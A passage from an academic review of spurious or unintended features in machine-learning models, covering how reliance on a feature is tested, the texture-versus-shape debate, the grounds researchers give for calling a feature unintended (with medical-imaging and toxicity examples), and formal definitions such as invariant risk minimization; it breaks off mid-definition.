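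As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film reviews, where words such as "awful" predict the label because they express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns they could test met the standard for reliance. This result shows that the classifier did not depend on those particular lists of words. It may still have used sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment and so would normally replace one negative expression with another.

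Edits to text also change more than their target. Reducing the overlap between two sentences means rewriting part of one, and when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution. When they ran the procedure on a classifier of toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but interjections failed for BERT when removed alone. In an audit of 100 accepted edits to sentence pairs, 94 preserved the correct label. In the other six, a changed answer could have been correct.

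### Heat maps and unsuspected features

A heat map, which doesn't require a list of candidate features, is meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's output. Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map on models whose reliance they had already established with the spurious score. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted signal, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

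When a model relied on a visible tag, the saliency maps usually highlighted it. They did much worse when the signal was a blurred background, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35. They also highlighted tags that models did not rely on. On photographs of dogs with a tag added, the simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not, so a bright spot on the tag was not evidence that the model used it.

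The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw a heat map, a concept test (which measures how sensitive a class is to a feature that the user names), the most influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

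| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning. The heat maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test rated it below 3, and a concept test requires someone to supply examples of the suspected feature. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might have done better, but expertise would not help much with a map that highlights the tag whether or not the model uses it.

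### Information that a model holds but does not use

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed the difference between what a probe can read and what affects the answer in a network trained to count black shapes. The network divides an image into patches and updates a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's numbers with those from an image with a different count did not change the answer.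 In the middle layers, where the probe was much less accurate, the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers the network has already gathered the count elsewhere. Their evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images.

The pattern also appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked these by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The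 gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the components on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

In earlier work on language, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered grammatical properties about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of this mismatch to sampling noise, which can make even an unused direction in the activations correlate slightly with the property. Probes can therefore suggest which features a model might rely on, but confirming that it does requires an intervention.

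### Do image networks favour texture?

Interventions can also mislead, because the result depends on the choice of edit. The best-known example is a long dispute over whether image classifiers recognise objects by texture or shape.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried silhouettes and outlines. Networks did badly, but the result was hard to interpret because they had never seen such pictures in training. The researchers instead made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images by redrawing one picture in the style of another, for example a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape 95.9% of the time, and the convolutional network (CNN) ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

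When the researchers trained the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. This showed that the architecture did not fix the network's preference for texture.

Burgert and colleagues, whose smoothing and shuffling tests found more reliance on local shape than on texture, object to the cue-conflict images on three grounds. The transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the point about backgrounds. Its experiments replaced each image's background with white and then gradually restored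 it, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They showed 20 people and a range of networks the same 800 images, either intact or with one cue suppressed. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the intact images the people and networks kept when a cue was suppressed.

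| | Texture smoothed | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 76% | 98% |

However, shuffling was a stronger edit than smoothing. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between the 80% and 28% results. Comparing people with networks avoids this problem because both saw the same images. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. Even if local shape matters most to this network, these results suggest that it depends on texture more than people do.

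*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the scoring as well as the images. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that manages 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When CNNs could choose any label they had learned, they identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the answers restricted to the benchmark's categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. From these averages, shape makes up 16% of the shape and texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second, although the networks and images were the same.

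People struggled with the images too. Agreement about the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues designed a new set of images to make each cue recognisable, and agreement about the textures rose to 0.80 on those. They also fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

The two main experiments measure different things, so their results can both be true of one network. Suppression measures how well a network performs without a cue, while conflict measures which cue determines its prediction when the cues indicate different classes. Suppose a network can recognise a cat from either its shape or its fur. Removing one cue does little harm because the other remains, but the network may still classify the cat as an elephant if its fur is replaced with an elephant's skin. The claim that "networks are biased towards texture"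 is therefore too vague to settle until someone specifies the edit, the images and the network.

### What to report

A claim that a model relies on a feature should come with four pieces of information:

- **Feature:** a definition precise enough for someone else to apply, ideally as code or a written rule. "Texture" is not enough if one team's version includes colour and another's does not.
- **Edit:** what the researchers removed or added, what they put in its place, and what else changed. If they compare two features, they should also report how strongly they altered each one.
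- **Comparison group:** the same inputs before the edit, or other inputs with the same label but without the feature. If the claim is that a model differs from people, people need to see the same edited inputs.
- **Size of effect:** the change in accuracy or probability in absolute terms, with its uncertainty and the number of examples. A ratio alone can hide a tiny effect, and a non-significant result from a handful of examples does not show that the effect is zero.

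## The grounds on which researchers call a feature unintended

Tests can show that a pneumonia model relies on the hospital an X-ray came from, but not whether that reliance is a fault. Researchers who consider it a fault may object that the hospital has nothing to do with the lungs, that the model will perform badly at other hospitals, or that patients will suffer. Often all three objections apply and it hardly matters which one a researcher chooses, but for some features only some of them apply.

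### Counting the reasons

Bell and Wang surveyed the literature to find out what reasons researchers give for calling a feature unintended. They searched Semantic Scholar, an academic database, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They took a random 200 of these and removed low-quality preprints and papers on other subjects, such as network design, where a "shortcut connection" is an extra link between layers. This left 49 papers, to which they added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies.

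The researchers each coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on a list of four grounds, which they call "pragmatic frames". With a research assistant's help, they screened the other 513 papers, then coded the 222 relevant ones and found no reasons that did not fit the list. The final sample was 287 papers.

| Ground | A model should use only features that... | Papers | Share of 287 |
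|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | still predict the label in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | have a causal link to the label | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could count under several headings. Authors mention a ground as their motivation more often than they state it as a definition, so the counts show what researchers worry about, which may differ from how they would judge a particular feature. The search terms matter too, since people who write about "dataset bias" may have other concerns. The article doesn't report how often the two coders agreed before they discussed a paper, so a gap as small as that between 36% and 28% may not mean much.

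### What each ground requires

Relevance is the most intuitive of the four. Grass is not part of a cow, so a cow detector should ignore it. But judging relevance requires a definition of the task, which authors tend to leave implicit. Kirichenko and colleagues, whom Bell and Wang quote, describe spurious features as "irrelevant to the true labeling function". That function is whatever rule the developers had in mind, so the definition implicitly refers to their intention.

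The list of available labels can also determine what counts as relevant. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many image classifiers, includes a picture of someone posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. The photographer would probably have described it as a picture of a person with a catch. The possible labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so "tench" is the only right answer and only the fish's pixels count as relevant.

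Researchers who judge a feature by its generalizability predict whether it will still indicate the label where people use the model, rather than asking what the task is. They can test that prediction only once someone has specified where the model will be used, because no feature generalizes to every possible dataset. In some datasets, its link with the label is reversed. Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely specify this. Authors instead use phrases like "natural distribution shifts" or "real-world scenarios", which could mean photographs from another city or from another continent.

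Whether researchers call a feature unintended can depend on where they expect the model to work. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which department of Mount Sinai Hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly classified all 5,805 test images from the wards and all 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. A pneumonia model that relied on the type of scanner could keep passing tests at Mount Sinai until the hospital replaced its machines.

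Someone building a tool for one population may reasonably care only whether it works for that population. *The Case for Local AI Development* examines software that screens former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, and warns that accuracy falls when the patients differ from those in the training data. For the paper's purposes, a model generalizes if it works for these miners.

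This ground can also miss features that should count as unintended. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumonia model might learn to assign a higher probability of pneumonia to any X-ray from a portable scanner, since hospitals use these scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Because that practice is common, the model might generalize well and still be of little use to a doctor.

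Researchers who appeal to human-likeness take people as the standard. Much of the dispute over texture and shape rests on this standard, because people's strong preference for shape made a network's use of texture look like a mistake. To apply it, a researcher needs an account of how people do the task, and Bell and Wang doubt that one exists for vision. Most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere. The researcher must also decide whether the model only has to match people's answers or has to reach them in the same way.

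People may not want a human-like model. Developers of medical software often hope to outperform doctors, and an employer may want a hiring tool because human recruiters are prejudiced. A model that finds a real sign of disease that no doctor can see would fail a standard of human-likeness.

Calling a feature harmful requires a view of which harms count. Researchers commonly distinguish allocative harm, where a system denies people something such as a job, from representational harm, where it depicts them in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which ranked women's résumés lower after learning mostly from men's, is an example of allocative harm. As an example of representational harm, Bell and Wang describe an image generator that draws nurses as women and chief executives as men. Most of the world's nurses are women and most chief executives of large American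 companies are men, so the generator has learned a real pattern. More data cannot settle whether it should draw the world as it is or a less divided one.

### The hospital on all four grounds

Bell and Wang introduce their question with the pneumonia study, and they too attribute the use of the metal token to the pneumonia model rather than to the network that identified hospitals. There is some evidence that disease models can use tokens directly. *Drop the shortcuts* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19 detection models that may do so. In the pneumonia study, however, the feature to judge is the hospital, and the token is only one sign of it.

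The hospital where an X-ray was taken is partly relevant to diagnosing pneumonia, even though it is not a property of anyone's lungs. Zech and colleagues give two reasons why pneumonia was so common in the Mount Sinai data. Most of the hospital's X-rays came from inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department, and these patients really were more likely to have pneumonia. Its criteria for labeling an X-ray positive were also looser, requiring only that the radiologist's report raise pneumonia as a possibility. A model that relies on the hospital is therefore partly estimating the patient's risk and partly predicting how the hospital labels its reports.

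The network trained on both hospitals did much worse in Indiana than on its own test data. Networks trained at one hospital, which could not gain by telling the two apart, showed no significant drop in Indiana. The one trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on its own test data and 0.725 in Indiana, and the one trained at Mount Sinai had 0.802 and 0.756. The combined network still had the highest Indiana score of the three, at 0.815, possibly because it had more training data. When the researchers held the size of the training set constant, the unbalanced sets gave lower scores in Indiana than the balanced one, but the uncertainty ranges overlap because Indiana had so few cases of pneumonia. Reliance on the hospital clearly inflated the combined network's score on its own test data, but the evidence that it made the network worse elsewhere is weaker.

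The human-likeness criterion gives a mixed result. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. But doctors do consider who the patient is and where they are, and Zech and colleagues list the lack of clinical history as a limitation of their study. A doctor who knows that four in ten X-rays from a ward show signs of pneumonia has good reason to be more suspicious from the start, but would not let that suspicion replace reading the image.

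The likely harm is that buyers would trust the network too much. The researchers set the combined network's threshold so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test. In the combined test, it wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia. When the researchers tested each hospital separately, it wrongly flagged 77% in Indiana, 77% at the NIH and 55% at Mount Sinai. A buyer who relied on the combined figure would expect far fewer false alarms than any of the three hospitals would get.

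For a tool that is supposed to work at any hospital, every ground supports calling reliance on the hospital unintended, though some support it more strongly than others.

### Words that name groups of people

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early classifiers trained on this kind of data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

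In the researchers' test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, then about 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic. For a classifier with no other information about such a comment, predicting "toxic" would be correct more often than not.

Bell and Wang treat reliance on the link between minority groups and online abuse as a case where generalizability and harmfulness conflict. They describe the link as a stable fact about the world, so a model that uses it may keep predicting well. But the model will also penalise members of those groups for mentioning who they are.

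The link between mentions of a group and toxicity varies by group. In the Wikipedia data, "bisexual" and "atheist" were rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall. In the dataset described in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 74.9% of texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 46.4% for white people, 32.6% for Native people and 38.3% for texts that targeted no group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists possible sources of the link, including who uses a site, the prejudices of the people who label the comments, and how the researchers chose which comments to label. If the link comes mainly from how the comments were chosen, it may not hold on another site, and relying on it would also fail on generalizability.

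How people use the scores also affects who is harmed, if anyone. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives every comment containing the word "gay" a high score. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay have their comments removed. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others, which is unfair to the other writers. If the website publishes all the reviewed comments together, the scores may not affect anyone unfairly. The model relies on the word equally in all three cases, so the researchers use "unintended bias" for the model's behaviour and "unfairness" for its effects.

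Whether a feature counts as relevant depends on how finely one describes it. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on sentences from HateCheck, a benchmark for detecting hate speech. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. The benchmark defines hate speech in terms of protected characteristics, so a model is supposed to rely on whether a sentence names a protected group. Which of the seven groups the sentence names should not affect the model's output.

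All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. Wang and Song then took each group's error rate and subtracted the average error rate on the other six groups' versions of the same sentences. On harmless sentences, the differences between groups largely disappeared. The apparent differences in the full benchmark came from reclaimed slurs, which it includes for only some groups. However, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still reports the older problem, describing classifiers that penalise neutral and even anti-racist text for naming a group.

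Two of the language models missed hatred of women more often than hatred of the other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 failed on the women's version of 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, although it had cited protected status for the same words about at least one other group. Adding the benchmark's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt did not close the gap. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the error rates show that the answer depended on the group.

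Hy4's treatment of women harms the targets of abuse. A test of harmless sentences would miss this harm, so a researcher who worried only about censoring innocent speech would find little wrong with the model.

### Hair colour and gender

A different disagreement concerns CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. According to Bell and Wang, 95% of its pictures of blond people show women. Networks trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well, and researchers routinely call this reliance spurious.

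Gender fails on relevance because a person asked about someone's hair colour would look at the hair. Generalizability is less clear, because the correlation between gender and hair colour might well hold in new pictures of celebrities but might not in pictures of schoolchildren. Bell and Wang think significant representational harm is unlikely, and suggest that researchers object because gender is a protected attribute. A standard network's accuracy is very unequal across the groups, but it is hard to say who is harmed if software mistakes blond hair for dark. Researchers who avoid every protected attribute as a precaution would judge the same network differently from those who want evidence of harm.

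### Race in medical images

The consequences are more serious in medicine, and the evidence is more contested. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot identify a patient's race from scans.

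The researchers looked for an explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of about 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. It attributes these predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

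Gichoya and colleagues also write that models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments do not show this, because the researchers trained the networks to predict race, not to detect disease.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 disease models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, demographic attribute, training method, settings and random seed. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often it missed a disease or wrongly called a sick patient healthy. They also trained probes to read age, sex and race from the models' internal activations. The more accurately a probe could read an attribute from a model, the larger the model's fairness gap tended to be, with correlations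 between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of disease and attribute that they list. This is consistent with the models using the attribute, but a correlation across models does not prove that they did.

Training methods designed to remove such reliance could close the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Choosing the model whose activations contained the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Only two of the six X-ray datasets record race, so the results for race outside Boston come from a single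 hospital system, Stanford's.

Later studies disagree about how much removing this information helps. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied large pretrained networks with a simple linear classifier on top. A probe could distinguish Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83. When the researchers removed all the information about race that a linear formula could recover, the classifier's AUC for detecting disease fell by 0.0015. The gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about two heart conditions that are correlated with race widened this gap to 0.079. The researchers suggest that the gap comes from differences in the diseases and images. However, they removed only the linearly recoverable information about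 race, and a small neural network could still predict race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a similar linear method to erase sex, race and age together, and found that it reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis. Kim and colleagues had removed age along with the two heart conditions and seen no systematic change in the age gap. The results may differ because the studies measured the gap differently. Suppose a model adds the same amount to every older patient's score. Older patients keep the same ranking among themselves, so the group's AUC, which Kim and colleagues compared, stays the same. But more of them now score above a fixed cut-off, so the share that the model wrongly calls healthy can change.

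Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried a simpler edit, cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs, and found a small effect. At an outside hospital, the AUC for reading race from a disease model fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. At the hospital where they had trained the model, cropping did not make race harder to read. They also note earlier evidence that racial differences in diagnosis tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

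If a disease model does rely on race, though, the four grounds lead to different kinds of judgment. Race fails the test of human-likeness because radiologists cannot see it in an X-ray, but so would any other sign they cannot see. Race may be linked to disease through poverty and other social conditions, which vary by place and over time, so relying on it is risky for a tool that will be used in different settings. Its relevance depends on the disease. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, and that a model should then rely on it to the extent of its real effect. They leave it to the people who deploy a model to decide whether race may stand in for social causes.

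Unequal error rates and unequal calibration between groups can both harm patients, and reducing one can worsen the other. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a model underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than those of board-certified radiologists. That is a strong reason to want equal error rates. But doctors also need calibrated risk scores, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have the disease. When disease rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot have equal error rates and be calibrated for every group. Among Yang and colleagues' models for classifying whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in errors between racial groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.64.

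### Does the fault lie in the data?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a relation between the data and what researchers expect of a model, and rarely a property of the data alone. The hospital looks like a counterexample, because a general pneumonia tool should not rely on it whichever ground one prefers, so the judgment does not seem to depend on anyone's point of view.

However, Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital. It classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly, and the metal token was an excellent feature for that task. The token is unintended on all the grounds in the pneumonia network because everyone has the same purpose in mind for that network. When the purpose is to identify the hospital, the token is intended on all the same grounds. Bell and Wang are therefore right on this point, and the counterexample fails.

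Whether a feature is unintended can depend on what developers want the model to do without being a matter of opinion. Developers can choose to build a tool for every hospital, but once they do, the results from Indiana count regardless of what they want. The word "expectation" blurs the difference between what developers want from a model and what they predict about the data, though only the prediction can turn out to be false.

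The survey also counted researchers' reasons for calling features unintended, rather than their verdicts on particular features. One researcher may reject a grassy background because it is irrelevant and another because the model fails on beaches, but both reject it. Bell and Wang did not measure how often two grounds lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature, so their figures cannot show how much of the field's disagreement goes beyond wording. Their clearest conflicts involve gender, sexuality and other traits of people, where acting on a real correlation can still be unjust. Naming a ground is not enough in those cases, because a team that objects to a model's use of race on the ground of harm still has to decide whether unequal error rates or unreliable risk scores are worse for its patients.

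## Formal definitions of an unintended feature

Relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harm are standards stated in ordinary language, so two researchers can apply the same standard to the same feature and disagree. A mathematical definition would leave less room for disagreement and would give a training algorithm something to optimise. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, but each misclassifies some familiar case.

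### Causes, tides and moonlight

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, a definition few machine learning papers adopt. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) formalizes the usual case, in which the variables have a common cause. Two variables meet its definition if forcing either one to a new value leaves the other unchanged, but the two are not independent. For example, children who sleep with a light on are more often short-sighted, but the light does not harm their eyes. Short-sighted parents tend to have short-sighted children and are also more likely to set up night lights.

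Bell and Wang's example of tides and moonlight has the same structure, with the moon's phase as the common cause. Neither affects the other, so floodlighting a beach would not change the tide. Someone who wanted to forecast tides could still use a light meter, after allowing for the tidal range being largest at both full moon and new moon, and would have no reason to call brightness an unintended feature. The forecast would fail under thick cloud or beside a street lamp, so its reliability depends on where the meter is used.

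The definition works less well for images, where the feature that designers want a model to use can be an effect of the label. For example, the animal in a photograph of a cow produces the cow's outline. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, complain that researchers now call any correlated feature "spurious" if it does not cause the label, even when the label causes the feature. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, avoids this by calling a feature spurious only if neither the feature nor the label causes the other. Under that definition the outline is not spurious, but neither is the chest tube in X-rays of a pneumothorax, which is an unintended feature, because the condition causes doctors to insert the tube.

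The direction of causation between an image and its label is unclear. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with an imagined conversation between two students about this. One reports the view that a handwritten digit's pixels are an effect of the number the writer had in mind. The other replies that most labels are annotations, which people produce by looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. On this second view, anything in a picture that influences the annotators is a cause of the label, which could include the grass in a photo of a cow. The argument does not apply to an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy, because nobody produced that label by looking at the image.

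*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a good argument, for language, that causes still matter. Complex systems usually consist of parts that change independently, and a move to a new setting alters only a few of them. How often reviewers praise pizza can differ between websites, but the meaning of "delicious" rarely does. A correlation that depends on such frequencies is therefore more likely to fail in a new setting. The lack of a causal link is a useful warning sign, but the light meter example shows that it is not enough to make a feature unintended.

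### Information that disappears at deployment

A definition can leave causes out and refer only to what a feature adds to a prediction. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part c and a remainder s. They call s spurious if it satisfies both of these conditions, where y is the label:

- in training, p(y | c, s) ≠ p(y | c)
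- at deployment, p(y | c, s) = p(y | c)

In training, s carries information about the label that c lacks, and at deployment it carries none.

Suppose two brands of scanner each produce half of the X-rays that show a certain shadow. In the training data, 60% of the patients with this shadow have pneumonia when the scanner is brand A, and 20% when it is brand B. At the hospital that will use the model, the rate is 40% for both brands. A model that learned the training rates outputs 0.6 for brand A and 0.2 for brand B, while a model that ignores the brand always outputs 0.4. The first model has a lower mean squared error than the second on the training data (0.20 against 0.24) but a higher one at the new hospital (0.28 against 0.24).

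Tanaka and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Let h be the model's prediction and h̄ the average of its predictions over the values of s, with c held fixed. The error at deployment is then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the variation that s causes in the output, which is 0.04 in the example. It is never negative, so a model that relies on s always does worse at deployment than the same model with that reliance averaged out.

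Their own application is software that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms look for the lowest point of a function using only the ranking of the points they have tried, so stretching the function's values without changing their order affects neither. When the researchers stretched 240 test problems this way, the algorithms' relative performance stayed the same on every one. But the R² of a model that used 59 numerical descriptions of each function fell from 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model that used only the 36 descriptions unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 both times. The fall is well established, but it is uncertain whether the smaller model would also do better than the larger one on other kinds of function, because the interval for the difference includes zero once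 the researchers allow for their choice of functions.

The other 23 descriptions still contained some useful information. When the researchers computed all 59 from the ranking instead of the values, the model scored 0.66 on both sets of problems. Tanaka and colleagues accept that one description can mix information that stays valid with information that does not. Their proof covers only the information that does not stay valid, which may not correspond to any feature a person could name.

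The definition also excludes the case of the star-and-moon network. Shape determined the label in those training pictures, so location adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Location therefore fails the first condition and does not count as spurious, although the network relied on it. Likewise, no other feature counts as spurious in a dataset where the intended feature predicts every label correctly.

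### Stability across environments

The second condition refers to deployment, which designers often cannot observe in advance. Arjovsky and colleagues use several training sets instead, collected at different places or times, and call them environments. They look for a representation Φ, meaning some summary of the input, on top of which a single classifier is the best possible in all environments at once. For the usual measures of error, this requires that

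E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every value h that the environments share.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al., 2019) requires a data representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. A correlation that changes from one environment to another fails this requirement. The paper illustrates this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the correlation between colour and label changes across environments. The label is whether the digit is below five, except that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

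| How often each feature matches the label | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but only the digit's relationship to the label is stable across environments. A network trained the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test. A network trained with a penalty for instability reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only grey digits. Training with the penalty required a record of which environment each picture came from, but no information that colour was the problem.

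Arjovsky and colleagues also state that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they count as valid if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. This holds because they allow so many environments. In one of their examples, an environment may set an effect of the label to one million regardless of the label, so no effect can be a stable predictor. With a narrower range of environments, effects that stay stable also count as invariant, as in the model Rosenfeld and colleagues use, where the label produces the invariant features. Whether a cow's outline counts as invariant therefore depends on which environments someone considers possible.

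The unintended feature's relationship to the label has to vary across the training environments, while the intended feature's stays stable. Two random halves of one dataset don't provide this variation, and colour would have counted as stable if it had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments. Splitting the data by some arbitrary variable can also make the intended feature's relationship to the label unstable.

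The method also needs enough environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied inputs that are linear mixtures of invariant features and features that vary with the environment. If the varying features have 100 dimensions, the method recovers the intended predictor from 101 environments but not from 100. With too few environments, some predictor that uses only the varying features even has a lower training error than the intended one. For nonlinear mixtures, they proved that a predictor can look almost identical to the intended one in training, nearly satisfy the penalty, and still have close to zero accuracy when the correlations reverse. The proof does not show that training will find such a predictor. Colour in the digits experiment is a single dimension, which may be why two environments were enough.

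A true cause can also fail the test. Suppose the label is the square of a single input X, and the spread of X differs between environments. X and −X give the same label, so the best straight line through the data is flat in every environment, and the only invariant linear rule ignores X. A more flexible model could use X, so whether a feature passes the test can depend on the type of model.

### Changing the feature in one input

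A researcher who already suspects a feature can ask what the model would output if that feature were different in a particular input. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

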